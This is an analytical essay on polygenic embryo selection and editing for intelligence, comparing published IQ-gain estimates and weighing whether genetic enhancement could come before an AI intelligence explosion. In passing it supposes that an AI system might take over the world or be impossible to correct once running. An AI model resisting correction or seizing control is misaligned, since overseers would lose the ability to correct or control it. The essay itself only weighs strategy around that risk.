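In 2014 Hsu expected researchers to be able to predict intelligence from DNA within ten years, using data on roughly a million people. Progress has been slower. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, built polygenic scores from the largest studies then available. These scores explained 24% of the variance in height but only 4.3% of the variance in IQ.

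Poor measurement is part of the reason. Much of the data comes from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people. Its reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.6, whereas repeated measurements of height are nearly identical.

A score for choosing embryos also has to predict differences between siblings, which is harder than predicting differences between strangers. If a variant is common in a region with good schools, people who carry it will do better on tests even if it has no effect on the brain, and a study of unrelated people may mistake it for a variant that affects intelligence. Parents' genes can also affect the home they provide. Siblings have the same parents and usually the same home, and each inherits a random selection of their parents' variants, so a score that predicts which sibling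 will do better probably reflects effects of the child's own genes. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that this test matters most for companies whose business is comparing embryos from one family.

The highest published figures come from a commercial score, which explains 16.4% of the variance in the Biobank test among unrelated people. Earlier scores had not exceeded 10%. Between siblings, the score's effect is 88% as large, which corresponds to 12.6% of the variance. A standard correction for the test's unreliability raises the sibling figure to about 21%. The correction is reasonable because genes influence ability, not luck on the day of the test. But the developers have kept their method secret, so outsiders can't verify the score's accuracy. In a smaller sample of American children who took ten tests, the corrected sibling figure was about 17%.

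Nearly all the people whose data went into these scores have European ancestry. The effect of the commercial score was about two-thirds as large for African Americans as for white Americans, and about three-fifths as large for a small group of East Asian Americans. The gain from choosing an embryo would shrink in the same proportion.

### Choosing one embryo

Calculating the expected gain in IQ from picking the highest-scoring embryo takes three steps. Suppose the score explains 10% of the variance in IQ and a couple has ten embryos.

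1. Across the whole population, the IQs that the score predicts have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.10, or 4.7 points.
2. Embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do. Half of the genetic variance lies between families and half within them, so the standard deviation among siblings is 4.7 × √0.5, or 3.4 points.
3. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The gain is therefore 1.54 × 3.4, or about 5 points.

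This gain is relative to the couple's average embryo. With five embryos, which is typical of an IVF cycle, the highest-scoring one lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the gain is 3.9 points. The gain rises with the square root of the variance explained, so a score has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

Extra embryos help even less. Karavani and colleagues derived an approximate formula in which the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos, and calculated that 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. The formula slightly underestimates this ratio. An exact calculation gives 2.1, which agrees with the simulations in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, where it took about 1,000 embryos to double the gain from ten.

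The calculation also assumes that the best embryo becomes a child, but that embryo may not survive freezing, may fail to implant or may end in a miscarriage, and the couple then has to use the next best one. If each of five embryos has a 40% chance of leading to a birth, and the clinic tries them from the highest score to the lowest until one succeeds, the expected gain falls from 3.9 points to less than 2. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients. Selecting from ten embryos with the best score available at the time would have gained about 3 points, but the feasible gains were 0.39 and 0.68 points.

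Parents who selected an embryo by its genetic score would have no way of telling whether they had gained anything. In a favourable example from Karavani and colleagues, the score explains 15% of the variance, and the score and the parents' own IQs together capture the entire genetic influence. If average parents choose from ten embryos, their child then has an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% chance of being between 88 and 125. About a quarter of such children would be below 100. The researchers also found that in 28 large families with grown children, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

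### Why the published estimates differ

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) is the best-known early analysis of how much embryo selection could raise IQ. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom simulated 10 million couples and found that the best of ten embryos would be 11.5 points above average. They assumed that siblings' genetic potential has a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that parents could see it perfectly. That is equivalent to using a polygenic score that explains half of all variance in IQ, about twelve times as much as the score Karavani and colleagues used five years later.

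The Infinitesimal, a blog on statistical genetics, instead estimates how good a score could ever become. A large study of siblings estimated that the common variants these scores use account for 14% of the variance in IQ within families. If that is right, using even a perfect version of such a score to select the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain only about 6 IQ points, less than the average difference between two tests of the same person a month apart.

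But this ceiling depends on how reliable the IQ tests were. The commercial score reaches 12.6% with a very unreliable test and 21% after correcting for that unreliability, so 14% cannot be a limit on predicting ability itself. If the tests in the sibling study were as unreliable as the Biobank test, the same correction would raise the ceiling to about 23% and the gain to nearly 8 points. Sequencing whole genomes could raise the ceiling further by including rare variants.

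| Basis | Variance explained | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues' score | 4.3% | 2.5 points | 3 points |
| Worked example | 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| Commercial score, between siblings | 12.6% | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |
| The Infinitesimal's ceiling | 14% | 4.6 points | 6 points |
| Commercial score, corrected for test error | 21% | 5.6 points | 7.4 points |
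| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, upper bound for common variants | 33% | 7.1 points | 9 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

None of these estimates subtracts losses in IVF. The papers differ far more in tone than in method, and nearly all the difference between the 3-point and 11.5-point estimates comes from the assumed accuracy of the score. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

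A small average gain can noticeably increase the number of very able people. If a whole generation gained 5 IQ points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1.3 per thousand to 3.8. But according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, probably no more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF for this purpose, since it is expensive and unpleasant. If a tenth of children gained 5 points, the share above 145 would rise by less than a fifth.

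*Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* reports that companies in some countries already sell polygenic tests of embryos, mainly to estimate disease risk. Fertility clinics do not offer these tests as standard care, and *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies have warned that the tests are not ready for clinical use.

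### Many generations in a dish

Choosing among one couple's embryos can't produce a child with any variant that neither parent carries. Breeders of plants and animals get around this limit by repeating the selection for many generations. *Iterated embryo selection* would do the same with human cells. In Shulman and Bostrom's description, it works like this:

1. Scientists read the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
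2. They take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which takes six months or less.
3. They combine the new eggs and sperm to make another set of embryos.
4. They repeat the process until large genetic changes have built up, and only then start a pregnancy.

MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) claims that the institute first described the technology in 2009, and EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman, then working there. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing independently of any interest in AI, described a very similar procedure in *In vitro eugenics* (2013), in which scientists would breed repeated generations of human beings in the laboratory.

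If each round added 5 points, six rounds would add 30 points in about three years. With the perfect genetic score that Shulman and Bostrom assumed, six rounds would add nearly 70. Both totals are too high, because selection reduces the genetic variation left for later rounds. A real score would also become less accurate with each round. It relies mostly on markers that lie close to the variants that matter, and forming new eggs and sperm reshuffles the DNA, which separates some markers from their variants. Breeders deal with this by measuring the animals and updating the score, but intelligence can't be measured in cells in a dish.

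Shulman and Bostrom also point out that the procedure would weaken the genetic tie between parents and child. A child might be more closely related to other children from the same programme than to its parents. Crossing the final cells with the parents' own would restore the tie, but according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* it would undo most of the work. Repeatedly crossing a small number of cell lines is also a form of inbreeding, so scientists would need many donors or would have to use part of each round to select against harmful recessive variants, which cause disease only when a person has two copies. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses that the first embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million, though a programme could spread this over many children.

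The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2016, Japanese researchers led by Katsuhiko Hayashi grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in a dish, with the help of cells from fetal mouse ovaries, and healthy pups were born from them. No team had reported a working human egg made this way by the end of 2025. That year, scientists at Oregon Health & Science University tried another method. They put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg and made the egg discard half of the skin cell's chromosomes. The egg kept a random assortment instead of one from each pair, so the resulting embryos were abnormal. Even a perfected version would use up one donated egg for every egg it produced.

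Iterated selection would need every step to work reliably many times, since errors from one round would pass into the next. A single round would be much easier and could still produce a couple hundred eggs. With 500 embryos and a polygenic score that explains 10% of the variance in intelligence, the gain would be about 10 IQ points, double the gain from ten embryos. Losing embryos during IVF would also matter much less, because the second- and third-ranked embryos would be almost as good as the first.

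### Editing embryos

Editing can add a variant that neither parent has, and the gain does not depend on how many embryos a couple produces. However, if about 40 variants separate people who are 15 IQ points apart, each adds a little under 0.4 points on average. Matching the 5-point gain from choosing among ten embryos would then take about 14 successful edits.

Editing would also require knowing which variants to change. A child who inherits a marker usually inherits the surrounding DNA too, including whichever nearby variant has the effect, so selection works even if nobody knows which variant that is. Editing the marker alone would do nothing. If researchers picked the right variant only half the time, they would need 80 edits instead of 40 for a 15-point gain, and the 40 wasted edits would carry the same risks as the others.

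The most common editing tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen place and relies on the cell to repair it. It sometimes cuts elsewhere, and the repair can delete a long piece of DNA. An embryo may also end up with the change in only some of its cells. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, one edit might be an acceptable risk for preventing a fatal disease, but 40 edits would harm about a third of the children. Newer tools can change single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

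Only a few children are known to have been born from edited embryos. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls in whom he had tried to disable a single gene, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. His edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was aiming for, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, and British law forbids it too. Since 2015, the US Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of the procedure.

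When a genome needs thousands of changes, writing new chromosomes from scratch might be easier than editing existing ones. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the cost of writing a complete human genome at around $1 billion and described this as probably decades away.

### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

Selection and editing could go much further if somebody removed the practical obstacles. Hsu argues that variants already present in the human population could combine to produce people as far beyond John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond the average person. His calculation is short:

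1. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence, and that each adds or subtracts the same small amount whatever the others do.
2. By chance, people differ in how many favourable variants they carry, with a standard deviation of roughly √10,000, or 100 variants.
3. If von Neumann was 6 standard deviations above average, he had about 600 more favourable variants than the average person.
4. Somebody with the favourable version of nearly all 10,000 would be roughly 100 standard deviations above average.

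Hsu acknowledges that this version leaves out how common each variant is. In another example in the same work, the unfavourable version of each variant has a frequency of 10%, so an average person carries about 1,000 of them and a person 3 standard deviations above average carries about 900. One standard deviation then corresponds to 33 variants, and removing all 1,000 would give a gain of 30 standard deviations instead of 100.

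Both numbers are far outside the range where IQ has a meaning, because the scale ranks people against one another, and a person 6 standard deviations above average already ranks first among about a billion. The figures are better understood as a claim that useful variants would not run out soon.

Farming offers some support for this. After more than 100 generations of selecting maize for its oil content, the difference between the highest and lowest lines was about 32 times the original standard deviation, and there was still variation left to select. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day, which probably no wild chicken has ever done. The maize figure overstates the possible improvement, though, because it compares a line bred for high oil content with one bred for low.

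Hsu's calculation works only if the effects of variants keep adding up. He has good evidence that they do among ordinary people. Relatives resemble each other roughly in proportion to the DNA they share, and cattle breeders predict milk yield well by adding up the effects of variants. He also argues from theory that sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in every generation, so natural selection works mainly on variants that help regardless of what they are combined with.

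But all this evidence comes from a narrow range. In Hsu's example, nearly everybody alive has between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable variants, and the calculation extends the trend down to zero. Suppose each variant removed helps slightly less than the one before, until the benefit disappears after 500 removals. The total gain would be 7.5 standard deviations instead of 30. Yet people 3 standard deviations above average would fall only 0.3 of a standard deviation short of what simple addition predicts. That would be very hard to detect, particularly since test designers adjust IQ scores to fit a bell curve. Hsu himself explains that strong interactions between genes can be almost invisible in the differences between ordinary people. This supports using addition to compare embryos, but weakens the case for applying it to a genome unlike any that has existed.

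But even the pessimistic curve ends above von Neumann's level of ability. Genetic methods that could reach only 6 standard deviations could still produce thousands of people with his ability. The exact limit, whether 7.5, 30 or 100 standard deviations, matters much less than whether anyone can identify the right variants and change them safely.

More intelligence would probably still be useful at that level. Hsu cites a long-running study of children who scored in the top 1% on mathematics tests at age 13 or younger. As adults, those who had scored in the top 0.01% did much better on measures such as doctorates, patents and tenured posts than those who had only just qualified. He adds that high ability seems necessary for success in research but is clearly not sufficient.

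### Harmful side effects

A genetic variant that raises intelligence may have other effects. Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who wrote *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009) about recent human evolution, warned that strong selection for a trait often brings harmful side effects. The standard example is the sickle-cell variant. One copy protects against malaria and two copies cause a serious blood disease, but the variant spread because malaria was killing so many people. Cochran and Harpending proposed that some inherited diseases among Ashkenazi Jews spread similarly, because one copy of the variant raised intelligence. This idea is very controversial. There is little direct evidence that carriers are more intelligent, and many geneticists think the variants became common by chance in a small founding population.

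The general warning holds even without that example. A variant that helps in one copy but harms in two would be especially dangerous in iterated selection, which tends to give every embryo two copies of whatever it favours. A score that adds up the effects of each copy would count the second as another improvement.

The evidence on side effects from a single round of selection is fairly reassuring. A press release about Karavani and colleagues' study, issued by AFHU, a charity that supports the Hebrew University, says the variants linked to high IQ are also somewhat linked to anorexia. Most of the other known links are favourable. Among American children aged 9 and 10, those with higher commercial genetic scores for intelligence had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and fewer psychotic-like experiences, and did not have more autistic traits. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic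 Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, also found harmful trade-offs between traits to be rare. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but the result is consistent with the data on children.

The Infinitesimal describes an analysis of UK Biobank in which variants that raised a person's own intelligence tended to go with lower intelligence in their children through some route other than inheritance, such as upbringing. The correlation between the two effects was −0.59. If this effect were causal, part of the gain from selection would disappear when the selected children became parents. The Infinitesimal considers a hidden bias in the data more likely. The analysts suggested that the kind of people who volunteer for Biobank might partly explain the result, but their simulation of such a bias produced a much weaker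 correlation. The same bias could be distorting the scores that companies use.

None of these studies can rule out side effects that appear only after large changes, because nobody yet has a genome changed that much. Hsu's chickens illustrate the risk, since hens that lay almost every day use so much calcium for eggshells that many suffer broken bones. Breeders can raise many birds to discover such problems, then breed only from the healthy ones. With children, a responsible programme would have to make small changes and follow each group to adulthood before going further.

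## Arguments over which would come first

The simplest reason to expect an explosion of machine intelligence before genetic enhancement is that AI research doesn't have to wait for children to grow up. People who expect the opposite order usually argue that unenhanced people aren't clever enough to build such machines, or that biology has a head start because human brains already work.

### Whether building AI takes smarter people

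In an essay for the science magazine Nautilus from around 2015, Hsu describes AI research as a search for the few intelligent programs among a practically infinite number of possible ones. Evolution did this search by brute force, with trillions of creatures over billions of years. Hsu thought people had little idea how to do it faster, and underestimated the difficulty because they see intelligence all around them. He expected the people who build the most advanced machines to be smarter than today's researchers:

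1. A handful of extraordinarily able people, such as Turing and von Neumann, led the computer revolution.
2. AI research already pushes very bright people to their limits. They adjust neural networks largely by trial and error and don't understand the results.
3. Somebody might stumble on a design too complicated to understand, but it is hard to imagine systematic progress without deeper understanding.
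4. By 2050, scientists will probably have begun to edit embryos for intelligence, so the people who design machines will be getting smarter too.

Hsu thought machine learning and genetic enhancement would advance each other. Machine learning would improve predictions from DNA, better predictions would lead to better minds, and those minds would invent better machine learning. But he expected enhanced people to drive change for the next hundred years, though machines might eventually surpass them. He also thought ethical concerns would slow work on machines once they reached human level, because experimenting on a conscious being is different from rebooting a computer.

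The third step has held up badly. Unenhanced researchers with very large computing budgets have improved AI systematically for years, although they still can't explain in detail how their models work. AI time horizons, for example, rose from minutes to hours between 2024 and 2026. Training does much of the searching for the right program automatically, so the researchers didn't have to find it themselves. Plant breeding, which supports Hsu's hopes for genetics, is also a counterexample to this step. Breeders were raising the oil content of maize decades before anyone knew what genes were made of.

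This doesn't settle whether people can finish the search without enhancement. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but made little progress on open research questions. If the remaining work depends on a few very deep ideas, Hsu could still be right about the last stage. Understanding may also matter more for safety than for progress, because trial and error can improve a system without showing how it will behave in untested situations.

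### Starting from a brain that works

*Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence*, a blog post whose author calls it speculative and probably wrong, compares gene editing to a program that rewrites its own source code. People are already intelligent, so gene editors would have a working design to improve, while AI researchers still have to create one. The author thought useful gene editing was plausibly much closer than human-level AI. If both led to exponential growth, only the order in which they started would matter.

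That last step works only if enhanced people and machines improve at similar rates. Suppose the research ability of enhanced people doubles every 25 years and that of machines every two years. If people start 50 years earlier, their ability will have quadrupled by the time machines reach the level people started from. Machines will then overtake them in less than five years. The post lists this problem among its own objections, along with the fact that nobody understands the brain well enough to know what to edit.

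Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, agrees that changing embryos would be too slow, because the gains would take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years to build up. He expects an explosion only when adults can edit their own genes. He predicts that later this century, amateur "biohackers" will use computer simulations and specialised AI to choose changes to their own brains, become cleverer, and choose better changes. Only a few of them would need to understand DNA in detail, because the rest would use simple software tools, much as most people use computers without writing machine code.

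*The biological intelligence explosion*, another online essay, describes a similar loop among professional researchers. Its author thinks that doctors may be able to alter dozens or hundreds of genes in adults within a couple of decades. At present, they can't deliver new genes to every cell, and the immune system attacks the viruses that carry the genes.

Even perfect delivery might achieve little in an adult, because many of the variants that affect intelligence may do so while the brain is growing. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who favours changing embryos, points out that an adult brain has already removed many of its early connections and fixed others in place. A developing brain can also partly compensate for an unusual gene, while an adult brain is less able to.

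Pearce's own example shows how quickly the side effects would become complicated. Scientists gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in memory. These "Doogie mice" learned better but were more sensitive to pain. A person who made the same change might then alter a second gene to reduce pain, and that could require a third change. Pearce expects software to keep track of all this, but it would need data on how the changes interact in people. He admits that proper trials would take decades and probably not get past ethics committees.

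Another old argument is that if a simple change could make people much cleverer, it would already have evolved. *The biological intelligence explosion* answers that the brain evolved when food was limited, and that food is now plentiful enough for a brain to use ten times as much energy. One reader replied that food isn't the limit, because blood leaving the brain has already given up much of its oxygen. Ten times the energy would therefore take roughly ten times the blood flow, which is more than a resting heart pumps to the entire body. Modern conditions may allow some improvements that could not have evolved earlier, but this one would require redesigning much more than the brain.

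Pearce also favours biology because he sees no progress towards conscious computers and thinks the fullest kind of superintelligence requires consciousness. This argument has little bearing on which would come first, because an AI system that designed better AI systems could start an intelligence explosion whether or not it was conscious.

### Why machines could move faster

According to Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, mass-producing greatly enhanced people would require everything that iterated embryo selection needs, plus artificial wombs and safe editing of many genetic variants at once. He knows of no animal that has developed in an artificial womb from fertilisation to birth. He guesses that each child would cost $100,000. At that price, $1 trillion a year, roughly what companies spend on AI data centres, would pay for 10 million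 children a year, about as many as are born in China.

He estimates that the whole process would take at least 40 to 50 years, including the time for the children to grow up. A smaller programme to produce a few thousand exceptional children could avoid some of these steps because it would not need artificial wombs, but it would still have to wait for the children to grow up.

AI developers can test a change far more quickly than geneticists can. Developers can stop a model, return to an earlier version, or make several copies and train each one differently. When one version works, they can run it everywhere within days. A geneticist has to wait about twenty years to learn whether a new combination of genetic variants makes people more intelligent. Nobody can copy the resulting adult, so every enhanced researcher needs a separate upbringing and education.

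Carl Shulman, the co-author of the early analysis of embryo selection, accepts that the time people take to grow up is enough to rule out a fast biological explosion. In the discussion under *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence*, he adds several reasons why even a successful technology would spread slowly:

- The children born in any year are few compared with the billions of people already working, some of whom are extraordinarily able.
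- Most pregnancies are unplanned, or the parents have no access to IVF.
- IVF accounts for only a few percent of births even in rich countries, and fewer parents still use its more advanced forms.
- Parents avoid risk, so they would adopt new methods gradually.
- Radical enhancement could have serious side effects, which would put off even more of them.

Suppose a country has four million births a year, 2% of them through IVF, and half of the parents who use IVF choose enhancement. Then 40,000 enhanced children are born each year. If careers last forty years, enhanced people will make up about 0.25% of the workforce ten years after the first of them start work.

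This would barely affect the average worker's ability. But it would produce 400,000 enhanced adults, and if they were all as able as von Neumann, they could transform science even as a small share of workers. Shulman's objection is therefore strongest when the gains are modest. His point about risk implies that modest gains are more likely, because far more parents will be willing to try a small, well-tested change than a radical one.

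In the same discussion, another reader thought a single great leap was possible if scientists learned how to make far cleverer people without trial and error, but ruled out a rapid series of leaps because each new group would need at least twelve years to become able to plan the next. Iterated embryo selection could produce such a leap, since many generations of cells can pass in a dish before anyone is born. But the gains can't feed back into research until the resulting children grow up. Genetics could therefore raise human intelligence a great deal without anything like the process that Good described.

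### From genes back to code

A reader of *The biological intelligence explosion* expects that a moderately enhanced person would at some point find it easier to build AI from scratch than to push biology any further. The AI would then improve at computer speed. In that case, genetic enhancement would come first, but the intelligence explosion would still happen in machines.

Readers of *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* argue that genetic enhancement would get harder after its early gains. At first, geneticists could combine useful variants that already exist in the population, without knowing how they work. Once these ran out, they would have to create new ones, which requires working out which DNA sequence produces a particular change in the brain. One reader compares genetics to an awkward programming language in which every part interacts with every other. Any programmer can write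 code that adds two numbers, but changing a fruit fly's genes so that its brain cells do the same would be a major research project. On this view, small changes to a person would be easiest to make in genes, but large ones would be easiest in code.

Other readers objected that living things are more flexible than this suggests, because breeders have turned wolves into unusual dogs. But breeding took a long time, and it has never made nerve cells switch as fast as a computer chip. Hsu's estimate that existing genetic variants could add tens of standard deviations is a better objection. If he is right, geneticists would not run out of useful variants for a long time, and enhanced people would have less reason to change methods.

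Knowledge also passes from biology to AI. Millidge argues that if scientists learned enough about the brain to redesign it, they could implement the same methods of thinking in software. He therefore thinks biology would come first only in a narrow range of circumstances. Genetics would have to advance quickly while AI stalled, and the enhanced people would have to choose not to build AI, or fail to.

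### Whether people should become smarter first

Some people expect machines to come first but wish they wouldn't. They fear that nobody will know how to *align* a very capable AI system, or make it act on goals people would approve of. If that problem is too hard for people today, it might be better to create more intelligent people before building such a system.

Muehlhauser examined this idea in 2013, when he ran MIRI, and was not convinced. One argument for it is that safe AI might require a team of people with IQs above 200, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build unsafe AI through decades of trial and error. But Muehlhauser thought people in the lower range could work out how to build safe AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and didn't have to race against unsafe AI. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't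 confident that these improve much above an IQ of about 140.

Muehlhauser also thought it would be very hard for safety researchers to keep the technology to themselves, unless the method had a drawback that only dedicated people would accept, such as a 10% chance of cancer. If everybody could use it, it would speed up the economy and science in general, including AI research. He thought this and the possible shortage of philosophical skill were the most important considerations. He leaned towards thinking that slower growth gives the world a better chance of building AI safely, which would count against enhancement. He stressed that these were quick thoughts, and that others at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with some of them.

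One of his readers pointed out that a team can also fail by wrongly believing it has succeeded. Greater ability might help most with this, because a cleverer team should be more likely to notice a missing detail. Noticing such mistakes matters a great deal if the first very capable AI system can't be corrected once it is running.

### Whether there is time

Benson-Tilsen thinks people should become smarter first and that there may be time for it. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he spent seven years at MIRI working on how to keep AI from destroying humanity, and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. He now works on the genetic enhancement of future children.

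The usual objection is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive too soon for genetic enhancement to help. *New cause area*, an essay from March 2026, defines AGI as a system that can learn and discover new things as people do, and could soon take over the world. It concedes that genetics will be almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but argues that nobody should be more than about 80% confident that it will. It says current models got most of their skills by copying what people had already worked out and written down. It also predicts that AI will do little for the most important research, because writing code was never what held that research back.

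METR's recent study of Anthropic suggests that AI help with code and experiments speeds up at least some important work. But the study measured progress on well-specified tasks, and doesn't show whether AI is getting better at the kind of discovery that Benson-Tilsen considers missing.

His second answer is that even a late solution has value. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, if it has not arrived already. It then has about a 5% chance of arriving between 40 and 50 years from now. If enhanced people could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, they would prevent a catastrophe in those cases and lower the total risk by about 5 percentage points. With a yearly chance of 10%, the reduction would be about 1 point.

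The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the enhanced people are certain to succeed. If they had a one-in-five chance, the 5 points would become 1. With the same 5% yearly chance, AGI would have an 87% chance of arriving within the first 40 years, before the enhanced people could help. So the argument may justify working on genetics, but it gives no reason to expect genetics to come first. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* has a similarly limited aim, recommending work that would help if AGI is 20 or 50 years away, alongside work for the next ten.

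Benson-Tilsen also argues that a pause in AI development would be worth much less if nobody used the extra time to find a lasting solution. He adds that so few people work on enhancement that one more would make a bigger difference there than in AI safety. He hopes that a believable plan for producing many brilliant people would weaken the case for building AGI, since those people could supply the cures and inventions that AGI's supporters promise. This seems optimistic, because AI companies expect to soon sell something cheaper than people, and a plan that would take decades to produce its first researchers would do little to change their minds.

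Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a post about funding for such projects, Benson-Tilsen still prefers the genetic route because he thinks it is quite likely to work, though it can help only future children and is harder to refine by trial and error. Billions of people already provide data on genes and intelligence, but there is nothing comparable for brain implants or drugs. In his *FAQ* on the timing objection, he concludes that a strong method for adults would probably need many experiments done one after another, and so might not arrive any sooner.

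A reader of the *FAQ* suggests another way there might be time for genetic enhancement before an intelligence explosion. Within a few years, AI systems might build their own successors without human help, but learn new skills only when a new model is trained. They could then discover anything eventually, but perhaps no faster than humanity does. A fast explosion would have to wait until the systems or people invented a quicker way for machines to learn, and nobody can predict how long that would take. In this scenario, machine self-improvement comes well before genetic enhancement, but an intelligence explosion might not.

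### Whether smarter people would speed up the wrong research

If a new generation included many more geniuses, some would go to work for AI companies. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (human intelligence amplification and existential risk), Benson-Tilsen collected the arguments that this would do more harm than good. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some make him hesitate.

The main argument is that extra intelligence helps some kinds of work more than others. Researchers working on AI capabilities can run many experiments in parallel and quickly see what works. Alignment researchers often can't test their ideas, because the most important problems may appear only in systems nobody has built yet. Their work may also depend more on patience, humility and judgement, which IQ tests don't measure well. Regulation would speed up even less, because it takes time to persuade officials and the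 public, most of whom would not be enhanced.

Enhanced researchers would not change which came first if they sped up work on safe and unsafe AI equally. Suppose that at the present pace unsafe AI is 20 years away and safe AI is 40. If enhanced researchers doubled the pace of both, the times would fall to 10 and 20 years. Unsafe AI would still come first, and people would have ten fewer years to prepare.

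Companies might also hurry to finish before the enhanced children grew up. The children might become overconfident from always being smarter than the people around them. Benson-Tilsen compares raising IQ without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

He had given his reasons for optimism in the companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, written as tsvibt (2025). There he asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and thinks it clearly wouldn't. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest one, so a higher level is probably safer. But somebody who agrees with Muehlhauser that slower progress is safer might think that lower intelligence would reduce the risk. The present level might also have an advantage that isn't a coincidence, because laws and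 institutions have adapted to people as they are.

His better argument is that good results usually take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but performing an operation that helps takes a lot of medical knowledge. If safe AI similarly requires more new ideas than dangerous AI, extra intelligence could help safety more. People may also get only one attempt at the problem, in which case they would have to solve it by thinking ahead, not by trial and error. This argument conflicts with the claim that alignment research makes poor use of extra talent, but both could be true at different levels of ability. Many fairly clever people might mostly speed up AI, while perhaps only a few extraordinary people could make it safe.

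Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter researchers would see the danger and stop, and that their warnings would be harder to dismiss. The evidence so far is discouraging. One reader of the second essay pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 145, but almost none work on the risks of AI. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, but the company kept building more capable models. People can understand a danger and still believe a competitor will go ahead if they stop. Higher intelligence might help them cooperate, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to compete.

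### The values of enhanced people

Millidge thinks enhanced people would be harder to align than machines, and might be as dangerous. Developers can often read an AI system's reasoning without its knowledge, test it in invented situations and retrain it if it behaves badly. Every copy of the retrained weights then has the correction. People differ from one another, can hide their intentions and often behave worse when they gain power. Geneticists could try to select for good character, but they would have to know how genes affect it in minds unlike any that have existed, and wait about twenty years for the results of each attempt.

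Several readers of *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* were less worried. One expected genetically engineered children to be about as ethical as other children, and noted that Einstein and von Neumann seemed to have fairly normal values. Others replied that neither man was close to superintelligent, and that very strong selection for one trait could change other traits unpredictably.

The disagreement depends largely on how much enhancement people have in mind. Many people already have IQs 30 points above average, so their behavior is observable, but nobody has ever met a person 30 standard deviations above average. Benson-Tilsen expects genetic enhancement to stop at a few standard deviations, because pushing any trait too far would damage health, for example through an oversized brain or an excessive metabolism. Stopping there would make enhanced people easier to predict but would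 also prevent a biological intelligence explosion.

Millidge also argues that people learn most of their moral values from their culture, so AI systems could learn them too. But the same reasoning applies to enhanced children, who would grow up in that culture with human parents. His stronger point is that people also inherit selfish drives, which developers don't have to build into a machine. Pearce agrees about the drives but considers unmodified human nature a greater threat than rogue AI, since people killed more than 100 million others in the twentieth century. He wants to edit out the tendency to violence, which would require knowledge of how genes affect character that Millidge says nobody has.

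A critic of Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* compares the project with the eugenics movement, saying that both promised too much, got the details wrong and appealed to people's prejudices. The critic adds that combining many variants could have side effects that take decades to measure. Benson-Tilsen replies that eugenicists wanted authorities to decide which traits were good, while he wants parents to decide for their own children. He would also discourage anyone from pressuring parents, and would pay for research to make genetic scores work equally well for people of every ancestry. These measures address the risks of coercion and unequal access, but not of unknown side effects.

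## Forecasts, dates and the scenarios that follow

Any genetic method that works on embryos can raise intellectual productivity only after the children grow up. How its timeline compares with forecasts for AI therefore depends as much on those years as on progress in genetics.

### When enhanced people could start work

A child conceived in January 2027 turns 25 in late 2052, and one conceived in mid-2027 turns 25 in early 2053. The dates below assume conception in the middle of the year.

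| Year of conception | Turns 18 | Turns 25 | Turns 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2046 | 2053 | 2068 |
| 2035 | 2054 | 2061 | 2076 |
| 2045 | 2064 | 2071 | 2086 |

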